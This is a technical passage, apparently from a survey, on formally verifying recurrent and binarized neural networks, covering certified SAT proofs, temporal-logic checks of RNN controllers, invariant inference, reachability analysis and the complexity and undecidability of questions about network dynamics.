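Every proven radius depends on an "unsat" answer, so a checkable proof is valuable too. Such proofs can be slow to produce and check with counter encodings. Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) avoided the counters with a SAT solver that handles threshold neurons directly, but standard proof formats did not cover the solver's reasoning. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), by Yang, Tan and colleagues, introduced a faster solver of this kind that also writes proofs.

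Their solver stores each neuron as a rule of the form "the output is on exactly when at least k inputs are on". As in the counter encoding, an input with a weight of −1 counts when it is off. For each rule, the solver tracks how many inputs are on and how many are undecided. In the all-ones example, neuron 1 will be on exactly when at least two of the other four are on now. Suppose the solver assumes that neuron 1 will be off and that neuron 2 is on now. Neurons 3, 4 and 5 must then be off now, so at most neurons 1 and 2 are on. But any state within two flips of the all-ones pattern has at least three neurons on, which contradicts the assumptions.

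When the solver learns from such a contradiction, it records the clauses it took from the neuron's rule. One of them is (y₁ OR NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃), which means neuron 1 will be on if neurons 2 and 3 are on now. A separate checker confirms that each recorded clause follows from the rule, then checks the rest of the proof. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct down to its machine code.

They tested the system on 960 robustness queries from Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. The disturbances are flipped input bits, as in the radius query. In 835 cases a counterexample exists, and running the network confirms it. The other 125 need a proof, and each tool had 500 seconds per query:

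| Solver and encoding | Queries solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, clauses only | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, inequalities over 0-1 variables | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues, neuron rules | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved almost every query, but its checker finished only about half of them within the time limit. On queries that both systems in each comparison certified, Yang and colleagues' solver and checker together were 18 times as fast as RoundingSat and its checker, and nine times as fast as CaDiCaL and its checker.

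The proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output was off, the solver rewrote the neuron's rule but did not update how it tracked the inputs, which led to wrong deductions. Yang and colleagues report that this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

A correct proof applies only to the formula given to the solver, including its rule for ties. For real-valued networks, rounding in the verifier is a further problem. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

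### When the same layer repeats

In 2017 Narodytska and colleagues suggested that verifiers could exploit the repeated layers of recurrent networks. For example, if a relation between neurons holds after one step from any state, it also holds after every later step, so the solver has to derive it only once.

Facts that depend on the size of the disturbance are harder to reuse at later steps, because the state may leave the ball of states with at most r errors. A one-step query can check for this by searching for a state in the ball whose successor has more than r errors. If no such state exists, the ball is an inductive invariant, meaning that no update takes a state out of it, and facts derived for the first step hold at every later one.

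Recovery may also make later steps easier. If every state in the ball has at most two errors after one step, the second step starts from a much smaller ball, in which more neurons have only one possible value. Kim and Luedtke's layer-by-layer method should benefit from this. The advantage is likely to be smaller close to the attraction radius, since some states may recover slowly.

Narodytska and colleagues and Kim and Luedtke used classifiers with at most four hidden layers, but a recurrent memory that takes 50 steps to settle needs 50 layers. With the counter encoding, one step of a fully connected network of 100 neurons with weights of ±1 takes about half a million variables, so three steps need about as many variables as the average formula in the 2017 tests. Encoding the neuron rules directly takes only 100 constraints per step.

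Memories that store several patterns usually include larger weights, but Yang and colleagues' neuron rules allow only weights of −1 and 1. Under these rules, a weight of 7 would need seven copies of the same input. RoundingSat's format accepts larger weights directly, but its proofs took longer to check in the classifier tests.

The condition is also stricter for a memory than for a classifier, because a single neuron that differs from u counts as a failure, while a classifier can have wrong neurons in its last hidden layer as long as the correct label still scores highest. If the user reads only some of the neurons, or can accept one or two errors, fᵀ(x) ≠ u can be replaced with a condition on the number of errors that matter. For a tolerance of two errors, the solver would look for a state in the ball that still has at least three errors after T steps. If there is none, at most two neurons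 are wrong at step T, but later steps could add more errors unless the two-error ball is an inductive invariant.

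## Networks that receive inputs at every step

If a new input u(t) arrives at every step, the update becomes

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

and the same state can lead to many different successors. Each starting state then has a tree of possible trajectories instead of a single one. To cover the whole tree, the encoding treats the inputs as unknowns, along with the starting state. With one binary input per step, there are about a million input sequences of 20 steps, but the encoding needs only 20 extra variables. An "unsat" answer then covers every permitted sequence.

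For example, a single ReLU neuron might update its value x to max(0, x/2 + u) at each step, where the input u can be anything from 0 to 1. If u stays constant, x converges to the fixed point 2u, which is different for each u. If u alternates between 0 and 1, x ends up alternating between values close to ⅔ and 4/3. Asking whether the neuron reaches a fixed point makes little sense when its input can keep changing, but x does end up in a limited range. If x starts anywhere from 0 to 10, it is at most 6 after one step, at most 4 after two, and at most 3 from the third step on.

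### Claims in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses claims of this kind. The formula □φ, read "always φ", means that φ holds now and at every later step. The formula ◇φ, read "eventually φ", means that φ holds now or at some later step. A system satisfies a formula if every trajectory from every permitted start does. Here are three formulas for the neuron, with starting values between 0 and 10:

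| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| □(x ≤ 10) | x never exceeds 10 | Yes |
| ◇□(x ≤ 3) | From some step onwards, x stays at or below 3 | Yes, from step 3 at the latest |
| □◇(x ≥ 1) | x is at least 1 again and again, forever | No; it fails if the input stays at 0 |

The order of □ and ◇ matters. When the neuron alternates between ⅔ and 4/3, it satisfies □◇(x ≥ 1) but not ◇□(x ≥ 1). For a network with inputs, ◇□ ("eventually always") is the closest equivalent of settling.

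Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use unrolling, lassos and inductive invariants to check LTL formulas on ReLU networks with inputs. Each technique suits different claims:

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | An inductive invariant in which φ holds | A trajectory that reaches a state without φ |
| ◇φ | A check that every trajectory reaches φ within k steps | A lasso, or an invariant, in which φ never holds |
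| ◇□φ | A check that every trajectory enters an invariant with φ within k steps | A lasso whose loop contains a state without φ |

The last row combines the techniques from the other two rows. For the neuron, two queries prove ◇□(x ≤ 3). The first unrolls three steps and shows that no trajectory is still above 3. The second shows that if a value is between 0 and 3, the next value is at most 2.5, so the range from 0 to 3 is an invariant.

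A lasso proves less here than in a network without inputs, because a different input can take the network out of the loop. But repeating the same inputs keeps the network in the loop, so a lasso can still refute a claim about all trajectories. These techniques can't settle every claim, because the general problem is undecidable.

### An agent and its environment

In many applications, the network influences the environment that supplies its inputs. At each step, the network (the agent) observes the environment, updates its memory and chooses an action that helps determine the environment's next state. The state of this closed loop consists of the environment's state and the agent's memory. If the environment is deterministic, each combined state has only one successor, as in a network without inputs. Disturbances such as wind can give a state several successors, so the possible trajectories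 form a tree again.

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) report knowing of no earlier method for verifying recurrent agents. They check what happens within a fixed number of steps by unrolling the recurrent network into a feedforward one. The feedforward network receives all observations at once, so it must carry later ones forward to the layers that use them. In the "input on start" version, the first layer multiplies every observation by the input weights, and the network carries the results forward. In the "input on demand" version, the network carries each observation forward unchanged and applies the weights at the layer that uses it.

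An MILP then combines the unrolled network with the environment. Each action depends on all observations so far, so the program contains a separate unrolled network for every step, each longer than the last.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that the agent should keep upright. The agent had 16 recurrent ReLU neurons and could push with a force of 1 in either direction. The pendulum started up to π/64 to the right of vertical, possibly moving further right. The claim was that after n steps, for n from 1 to 8, the pendulum would not be more than a chosen angle to the left of vertical.

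With four or more steps, input on demand was faster in every test. At eight steps, its queries took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 240 to 693 seconds for input on start. One likely reason is that input on demand stores each waiting observation as two numbers (the pendulum's angle and speed), while input on start first multiplies it by the input weights and stores 16. The eight-step program had 4,970 variables with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start.

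The solver also found a failure. When the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes left three times in a row without pushing it back, and the pendulum ends up 0.046 radians to the left, just over the limit of π/70.

The pendulum's equations are not piecewise linear, so Akintunde and colleagues approximated them with a ReLU network. The later work on closed loops also uses piecewise linear approximations. A proof then applies only to the approximation, as it does when a lookup table replaces tanh.

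### One copy of the network per step

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid the repeated unrolled networks by using a recursive MILP, which defines the agent's memory at each step from its memory at the previous step. Each extra step adds only one copy of the agent and the environment, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps.

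Hosseini and colleagues' 2025 method first tries a cheaper technique, bound propagation through time, which carries the range of each variable from one step to the next. Their example is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

```
y1 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
next z = max(0, z + y1 − y2)        z starts at 0
```

y₁ never exceeds y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, and z is always 0. Bound propagation treats their ranges separately, 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, which allows z to grow by 1 at each step. It can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. The MILP preserves the relation between y₁ and y₂, so it can prove the same bound after three steps as well.

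Even when the ranges do not prove the claim, they can reduce the number of binary variables in the MILP. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no binary variable.

The 2025 tests compared all three methods on a simulated moon lander in wind. The agent had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each, and the claim was that the lander's tilt would be below a given angle after a certain number of steps. These are the times in seconds for an angle of π/10, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

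| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | With bound propagation (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 440.4 | 28.9 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 8,295.2 | 83.5 | 55.5 |
| 10 | over limit | 1,783.5 | 453.0 |

Replacing unrolling with the recursive MILP gave the largest speedup, about 100 times at five steps. Hosseini and colleagues describe the further speedup from bound propagation as around tenfold for larger numbers of steps, but it was only about fourfold at ten steps. Bound propagation alone settled a few of the shortest queries almost instantly.

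They also tested systems of two and four agents that move towards landmarks, each with two recurrent layers of 8 neurons. The claims they checked combined "always" and "eventually" over at most nine steps, and solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Proofs without a time limit

Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 paper also introduced the first method for checking "always" claims about recurrent agents over an unlimited number of steps. To check that the environment always stays in a set of states C, the method first finds a set containing every action the agent could take while its observations come from C. It then checks whether any action in this set can take the environment from a state in C to a state outside it. If none can, the environment never leaves C.

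This check is sound but can fail on true claims, because it combines every state in C with every possible action. For example, suppose a cart must stay between positions 0 and 10, and an agent moves it one unit left when it is above 5 and one unit right otherwise. The cart never leaves the range, but the check can't prove this because it includes a left move from position 0, which the agent never makes.

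The 2025 method searches for an invariant over the environment and the memory together, in two ways. The first starts from the permitted starting states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until nothing new appears. This gives the smallest invariant. The second starts from all states, reachable or not, and applies the update repeatedly, which shrinks the set. If φ holds for every state left in the set after t steps, and also during the first t steps from the permitted starting states, it always holds.

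The neuron that computes max(0, x/2 + u) shows how the two searches differ. Suppose it starts at 0, its conceivable values are 0 to 10, and the claim is that x never exceeds 3. The first search finds an upper limit of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never finishes because each step adds new values closer to 2. The second search shrinks the range to 0–6, 0–4 and then 0–3, which proves the claim. Neither search finishes for the stronger claim that x never exceeds 2, although the range from 0 to 2 is an invariant that would prove it.

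Hosseini and colleagues tested the searches on a cart that balances a pole. They checked four versions of the claim that the cart would always stay within one unit of the centre while the pole's angle stayed at or below a limit between π/40 and π/10. As written, the formula limits the angle in only one direction. The method refuted all four versions within three seconds each for an agent with one layer of 16 neurons, and proved all four in 5 to 12 seconds for an agent with two such layers.

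An agent with one layer of 32 neurons was harder to verify. The method proved the claim for π/40 in 41 seconds but ran out of time for π/30 and π/10, although the first proof implies both weaker claims. Trying a stronger claim can therefore help when the original one is too hard to prove.

For "eventually" claims, the method searches for a lasso, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state, that avoids the goal. The algorithm in the paper compares the sets of states reachable at two different steps and reports a lasso if they overlap. With several starting states, this check can report a lasso that doesn't exist. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at every step. It can have the value 1 both at the start and after one step, but no trajectory returns to an earlier value. The solver must look for a single trajectory that visits the same state twice, with the same memory both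 times.

The test case for "eventually" claims was a pendulum that should swing up to nearly vertical from an uncertain starting position, so a refutation is valid only if the program imposes this condition. With up to 20 steps, queries took 32 to 183 seconds for an agent with 10 recurrent neurons and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For an agent with two layers of 10 recurrent neurons, three of the four queries exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

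### Replacing the memory with a bound

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid copying the network at all. They consider ReLU networks whose inputs are free within given limits. Their example is a neuron that adds up its inputs, computing max(0, x + u) with u between −3 and 3 and x starting at 0. The claim is that its output stays below 16 for the first five steps. Their method has three stages:

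1. Replace the memory with an ordinary input m, the value stored from the previous step, and add another input t for the number of the step. Guess a bound on m that depends on t, here m ≤ 3(t − 1).
2. Check that the bound is inductive. It holds at t = 1, where m = 0. If m is at most 3(t − 1), then the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is what the bound allows at step t + 1.
3. Use the bound to check the claim. At t = 5 the bound gives m ≤ 12, so the output is at most 15.

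Stages 2 and 3 are queries about a single feedforward network, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network. It has only one more neuron than the original network, no matter how many steps the claim covers. Unrolling would need five copies of the original here.

The guessed bound can be too tight or too loose. A bound of 2(t − 1) fails the inductive check because an input of 3 at the first step gives a value of 3, and the bound allows only 2. A bound of 4(t − 1) passes the check but allows m = 16 at step 5, so the solver finds a false counterexample with an output of 19, which the real neuron can't produce. A binary search therefore raises the factor when the inductive check fails and lowers it when the claim does not follow from the bound. In this example, any factor that is at least 3 and less than 3.25 works. If even the tightest inductive bound is too loose, the result is inconclusive.

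Linear bounds work poorly for networks that settle into a limited range. For the neuron that computes max(0, x/2 + u) and starts at 0, the best bound of this form on the stored value m at step t is m ≤ t − 1. At step 100 this bound allows a value of 99, but the true value is always below 2. With this bound, the method can prove that the output is at most 3 only for the first five steps. The constant bound m ≤ 2 would prove the claim for any number of steps.

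With several memory units, the bounds depend on each other. Suppose unit 1 computes max(0, m₁ + m₂ + u), with u at most 3. If m₂ is always 0, the bound m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) is inductive. If m₂ can be as large as 2(t − 1), that bound fails at t = 4, because the next value can reach 24 + 6 + 3 = 33, above the limit of 32. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use an MILP to choose the bounds for all units in a layer together. The MILP covers every time step, but only for one layer, and it was never the bottleneck in their tests.

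The method was tested on six networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. Each had about 220 neurons, of which only 2 to 8 were recurrent. The test inputs were 25 vectors of 40 values, each held constant except for a disturbance that could change every value by up to 0.01 at each step. The claim was that after 2 to 20 steps, the label with the second-highest score would not overtake the correct one.

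The method proved 1,919 of the 2,850 claims (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 remained undecided. The number of recurrent neurons in a layer made a large difference. The method proved every claim for the two networks with two recurrent neurons per layer. For the network with a layer of eight, it proved all 25 claims about two steps, five about three steps, and only two for each larger number of steps.

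When the bounds were tight enough, the number of steps mattered little. On a smaller network, the method took 2.5 seconds to prove a claim about 180 steps, while Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

### A decision task with 110 steps

*Verification of recurrent neural networks for cognitive tasks via reachability analysis* combines exact sets of states with invariants. In the task, dots on a screen move randomly, but on average either left or right, and the subject must report which. The researchers trained a network of seven recurrent ReLU neurons to do this over 110 steps. The first 10 steps are a waiting period, the next 50 provide noisy evidence about the direction, and the last 50 are for the response. The network counts as having made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5.

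One claim was that the network chooses correctly whenever every piece of evidence lies within a given range on one side of zero. Another was that a single strong signal in the opposite direction doesn't change the choice. This matters to neuroscientists because some theories hold that the brain adds up evidence over time, while others hold that a brief, strong signal can trigger a decision. The researchers also wrote a query for an output that oscillates or changes direction near the end, but left it for future work.

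Their program represents all states the network can reach at each step as a collection of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. Within one activation region, the network maps a polytope to another polytope. If a polytope extends across several regions, an MILP solver finds them and the program splits the polytope accordingly. The number of pieces can therefore grow exponentially, and the researchers tried three ways to limit it:

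- Interval arithmetic gives a quick estimate of the outputs that a polytope can lead to. If all of them are correct, the program drops the polytope.
- The program can merge pieces that came from the same polytope into one larger polytope. If the larger one also leads to wrong outputs, the program goes back and follows the exact pieces for longer before merging again.
- The program can look for an invariant by pushing a polytope's faces outwards until the polytope contains its own successors. The limits on the input stay the same throughout each phase, so one invariant can cover all the remaining steps of that phase.

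They tested the first claim on 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared their methods with NNV, a verification toolbox that describes sets of states differently:

| Method | Ranges settled (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Polytopes with interval arithmetic | 23 |
| The same, with merging and refinement | 25 |
| The same, with invariants | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 19 |
| NNV, approximate | 25 |

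Together, the invariant method and NNV settled the claim for all 30 ranges, showing that it was true for 27 and false for three. NNV took half a second on each of the three ranges that only it settled, while the polytopes in the researchers' own program gained about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. The claim about a single opposing signal was harder to settle. Of 48 cases, the invariant method settled 23 and exact NNV settled 29. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, yet another way to describe such sets.

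The researchers also tried SPACER, a general-purpose model checker built into the SMT solver Z3. It could solve variants of the first claim but took more than 20 hours, mainly because it calculates with exact fractions, which become very long over many steps. For example, multiplying a weight with three decimal places by itself over 110 steps gives a number with up to 330 decimal places.

The polytope program uses floating-point numbers instead, which keeps each calculation short but makes the results sensitive to rounding errors. The researchers believe these errors are insignificant but did not prove it.

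## What makes the questions hard or undecidable

Checking that a given state is a fixed point takes one update, but deciding whether a network has any fixed point can require a search through exponentially many states. Some questions are even harder, and some have no general algorithm for networks that compute with exact real numbers.

Complexity theory groups questions by the resources needed to answer them. A question is in P if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network's description. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the existence of a fixed point, the certificate is the fixed point itself. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because an algorithm can translate every other NP question into any of them in polynomial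 time. #P contains the problems of counting these certificates. A question is in PSPACE if an algorithm can answer it using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A question is undecidable if no algorithm stops with the correct answer in every case.

| Question | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this state a fixed point? | Threshold neurons | Polynomial time |
| Is there a fixed point? | Threshold neurons | NP-complete |
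| Is there a cycle of period k? | Threshold neurons | NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 2 |
| How many fixed points are there? | Threshold neurons | #P-complete |
| Does this starting state lead to a fixed point? | Threshold neurons | PSPACE-complete |
| Does this starting state ever lead to a given target? | ReLU neurons, exact numbers | Undecidable |
| Do all starting states converge to one fixed point? | ReLU neurons, exact numbers | Undecidable |

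These are worst-case results. They describe the hardest networks of each kind, and a particular network may be much easier.

### Fixed points and the partition problem

PARTITION is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Floréen and Orponen turn any such list a₁, …, aₖ into a network of k + 2 neurons that has a fixed point exactly when the list has an equal split. Each neuron has a value of ±1 and a threshold of 0, the weights are symmetric, and a neuron whose weighted inputs sum to exactly 0 becomes +1.

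Neurons 1 and 2 check the split. Each of the others represents one number, with +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Let c be the total of the list. For the list (1, 1), c is 2 and the weights are

```
            n1   n2   n3   n4
neuron 1    −2    2    1    1
neuron 2     2   −2   −1   −1
neuron 3     1   −1    1    0
neuron 4     1   −1    0    1
```

In general, neuron 1 has weight −c from itself, c from neuron 2 and aᵢ from the neuron for the i-th number. Neuron 2 has the opposite weights. Write D for the sum of the first group minus the sum of the second. The weighted sum of neuron 1 is then s = c(x₂ − x₁) + D, and that of neuron 2 is −s. There are four cases:

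- If both neurons are at −1, both need negative sums to stay there. But s and −s can't both be negative.
- If neuron 1 is at +1 and neuron 2 at −1, then s = D − 2c. Since D is at most c, this is negative, and neuron 1 changes.
- If neuron 1 is at −1 and neuron 2 at +1, then s = D + 2c. Since D is at least −c, this is positive, and neuron 1 changes.
- If both are at +1, then s = D. Neuron 1 stays only if D ≥ 0 and neuron 2 only if −D ≥ 0, so D must be 0.

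Only the last case allows a fixed point, and it requires an equal split. Conversely, when neurons 1 and 2 agree, their signals to every other neuron cancel. Each of those neurons then receives only its own value and keeps it, so every equal split gives a fixed point.

For the list (1, 1), the state (1, 1, 1, −1) gives the sums 0, 0, 1 and −1, so it is stable. For the list (1, 2), D is always odd, so the network has no fixed point. A fast algorithm for finding fixed points would therefore solve PARTITION quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

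The proof depends on large weights because PARTITION is hard only when its numbers are large. A simple program can solve it in time proportional to k × c by recording which sums the first few numbers can reach. The proof also depends on the two negative self-connections. If no neuron has a negative connection to itself, a symmetric network always has a fixed point, because updating the neurons one at a time leads to one. An ordinary Hopfield network therefore always has a fixed point.

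### Counting stable states

A more useful question is whether a Hopfield network has stable states besides the intended ones. Floréen and Orponen construct networks without self-connections that always have two stable states, a pattern and its mirror image. A third exists if and only if a given list of numbers can be split into two groups of equal sum and equal size, which is also NP-complete to decide. So even with a single stored pattern, it can be hard to rule out spurious memories other than the mirror image.

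In the first construction, each equal split gives exactly one fixed point. Counting the fixed points is therefore as hard as counting the splits, which is #P-complete. Floréen and Orponen prove the same for networks without self-connections.

Measuring a basin of attraction is hard for similar reasons. Counting the states that reach a given stable state in one synchronous step is #P-complete, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. (Computing the attraction radius is NP-hard, as the discussion of robustness noted.)

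Approximate counting is easier in theory, because a randomised algorithm can get close to the true count with only polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. This fits Kabir's tests, in which the approximate counters did best.

### Cycles of a fixed period

Finding cycles is NP-complete even when the period is small and all weights are ±1. Bridoux, Gaze-Maillot and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of limit-cycle problems in Boolean networks*, prove this by building a 3-SAT formula into a network. For a formula with n variables and m clauses and a period k of at least 2, the network has n + m + k neurons:

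- Each variable has a neuron that copies itself, so it keeps its starting value forever.
- Each clause has a neuron that switches on if at least one of the clause's literals is true.
- The remaining k neurons form a ring. Neurons 2 to k each switch on if the neuron before them was on and they were off. Neuron 1 follows the same rule, but only if every clause neuron was on.

If the variables satisfy the formula, activity can pass around the ring one neuron at a time and return to its starting point after k steps. If they don't, neuron 1 of the ring switches off permanently, the other ring neurons then switch off too, and the network settles. The network therefore has a cycle of period k if and only if the formula has a solution. Each rule is an AND or OR of values and negated values, so one threshold neuron can implement it. A similar construction shows that fixed points are also hard to find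 in asymmetric networks, even when the weights are no larger than the number of clauses.

Deciding whether a network has a cycle of length k is in NP, because one state of the cycle is a certificate that can be checked by running k updates. For symmetric weights, the answer is always no when k ≥ 3, because such networks have no cycles longer than two steps.

If the user can also choose the order in which groups of neurons update, the difficulty depends on what the order should achieve. Bridoux and colleagues show that deciding whether some order produces a cycle of period k is still NP-complete. Deciding whether some order avoids every cycle of period 4, for example, is harder, because the solver would have to find an order and then prove that no state lies on such a cycle, which is itself a SAT problem. This question is complete for NP^NP, the class of problems that would be in NP if any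 SAT query could be answered in a single step.

### Majority as a switch

In June 2026 Drobyshev and Bokov worked out which kinds of rule make cycles hard to find. They consider families of rules that are closed under composition, meaning that feeding the output of one rule into another gives a rule in the same family. For each family and each fixed period of at least 2, the problem is either NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time.

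One of the smallest hard families consists of everything that can be built from the majority of three inputs. A threshold neuron computes this majority with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. If one input is a signal s and the other two are control inputs u and v, the output is

| u | v | Majority of s, u and v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | s |
| 1 | 0 | s |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A majority neuron with one signal input and two control inputs passes the signal through when the control inputs differ, and otherwise takes their common value. For example, suppose neuron 1 takes the majority of neuron 2 and two constant inputs, u and v, while neuron 2 copies neuron 1. If u and v differ, the two neurons can alternate between 10 and 01, but if u and v agree, neuron 1 is stuck at their common value and the cycle disappears.

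Drobyshev and Bokov use this switch to encode 3-SAT. A signal travels around a ring of k neurons and must pass through a chain of majority gates on each lap. The control inputs of each gate are a clause test and a consistency test, which checks that a variable and its negation don't both count as true. The signal passes through every gate only if all the tests succeed, or all succeed with 0 and 1 exchanged. In both cases the variables give a solution to the formula.

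The signal crosses the whole chain in a single update, so the rule for that ring neuron is a circuit of many majority gates. This result therefore does not directly cover networks in which every neuron is a single majority gate.

The other two minimal hard families mix AND with OR, as in x OR (y AND z). Three kinds of rule are easy:

- **Purely disjunctive rules** use only OR and constants. After t steps, a neuron is on if a path of exactly t connections leads to it from a neuron that was on at the start, or if a constant 1 has reached it. Finding cycles becomes a question about paths in the wiring graph.
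- **Purely conjunctive rules** use only AND and constants. The same reasoning applies to neurons that are off.
- **Affine rules** add their inputs modulo 2, possibly with a constant. The condition fᵗ(x) = x is then a system of linear equations modulo 2.

The affine network f(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁ XOR x₂) satisfies f³(x) = x for all four states, but only 00 is a fixed point, so the other three states form a cycle of period 3.

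Several earlier examples are among the easy cases. The eight-state network uses only copying and OR, so it is disjunctive. The ring of 16 neurons is affine because every neuron copies or negates another. A single threshold neuron can't compute XOR, so affine threshold networks consist only of constants, copies and negations.

The easy and hard cases are different for fixed points than for cycles. If every neuron computes a majority, the state with all neurons off is always a fixed point, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but the question about cycles is NP-complete. Drobyshev and Bokov stress that their result doesn't mean networks used in applications are typically hard to analyse.

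### Networks that count

If the starting state is known, the network can follow only one trajectory, so checking whether it eventually reaches a fixed point requires no search. But that trajectory can be extremely long.

A binary counter made of threshold neurons shows why. To add 1 to a binary number, flip every bit whose lower bits are all 1. Each bit xᵢ needs two helper neurons, pᵢ and qᵢ:

```
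pi switches on if   (i − 1)·xi + x1 + … + x(i−1) ≥ i − 1
qi switches on if   x1 + … + xi ≥ i
xi switches on if   pi − qi ≥ 1
```

The neuron pᵢ turns on if bit i is on or all lower bits are on, and qᵢ turns on if both are true. Bit i should be on next if exactly one of these two conditions holds, that is, if pᵢ is on and qᵢ is off. If every neuron is off at the start, the bits show each number for two steps, giving 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on.

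With 30 bits, the network has 90 neurons and a cycle of 2³¹ steps. Adding one neuron can turn this cycle into a transient. The new neuron switches on when all 30 bits are on, keeps itself on and switches all the other neurons off. The 91-neuron network settles after about 2.1 billion steps, so proving this by unrolling would take over two billion copies of the update map.

However, simulation can answer the question with little memory. A program stores only the current state and an n-bit step counter, because a network that hasn't settled after 2ⁿ steps never will. The question is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, because threshold neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network of them can simulate any computer with limited memory. If a polynomial-time program could always translate the question into a SAT formula, NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers consider very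 unlikely.

The question of whether every starting state settles is also in PSPACE, because a program can try the states one after another and reuse the same memory. Floréen and Orponen cite a proof by Porat that this question is NP-hard for asymmetric networks.

Symmetric networks always reach a fixed point or a cycle of period 2, but they can take exponentially long to do so. *The Computational Power of Discrete Hopfield Nets with Hidden Units* (Orponen, 1996) proves that Hopfield networks of polynomial size can compute exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that each input length can have a different network. Predicting the final value of one neuron can therefore be as hard as predicting the result of any computation that uses polynomial memory.

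If the weights can grow only polynomially with the size of the network, Orponen's networks compute only the functions in P/poly, the polynomial-time equivalent of PSPACE/poly. This is because the energy bound limits the number of steps that networks with small weights take to settle, so a program can simulate them in polynomial time.

### What rounding changes

A network of n neurons that each store b bits has 2ⁿᵇ states, so every question about its long-run behaviour is decidable, even if there are too many states to check one by one.

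For a single step, rounding leaves the problem in the same complexity class. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, for ReLU networks with fixed numerical precision, deciding whether some input and its output satisfy given linear conditions is NP-complete, as it is with exact numbers.

Sena and colleagues' remark that fixed-point arithmetic takes more computation in theory needs qualifying. Henzinger and colleagues had earlier shown that a related problem is PSPACE-hard. But Alsmann and colleagues point out that this problem allows conditions on individual bits, which can describe far more complicated sets of inputs and outputs than linear inequalities can. Even with such conditions, the problem stays NP-complete if the network's weights already have the fixed precision. The known PSPACE-hardness result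 is for a network with exact weights and a separately specified precision.

Unrolling a recurrent network gives a feedforward one, so questions about a polynomial number of steps are still in NP. Harder questions arise when no polynomial limit on the number of steps is known.

### A program in three real numbers

Exact numbers can be arbitrarily large or have arbitrarily many digits, so a few neurons can have unlimited memory. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses this to simulate a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

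Here is a short program:

```
0: add 1 to counter A
1: if counter B is 0, go to line 0
2: stop
```

A ReLU network can carry out one instruction per pass. Let L be the line number, and let A and B be the counters:

```
u = max(0, 1 − L)                                 1 on line 0, otherwise 0
v = max(0, 1 − max(0, L − 1) − max(0, 1 − L))     1 on line 1, otherwise 0

next A = A + u
next B = B
next L = L + u + v − 2·max(0, v − B)
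```

The last term of the final line equals 2 only if the program is on line 1 and B is 0, in which case L returns to 0. The program stops after two passes if B starts at 1, but if B starts at 0, it jumps back every time and A grows forever, so the network never settles or repeats a state.

In this example, the invariant B = 0 proves that the program runs forever. No algorithm can find a proof for every program that runs forever, so no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network ever reaches a given set of states.

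Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem remains undecidable for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, starting from a single state. It is also undecidable for networks with one hidden layer, though these need more inputs and take seven passes to do what the deeper network does in one.

The problem is still semi-decidable. Unrolling the network one step at a time will eventually find a trajectory that reaches the target if one exists, but the search may continue forever if none does. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for sets of starting states, and for controllers whose environment belongs to a class that includes piecewise linear maps.

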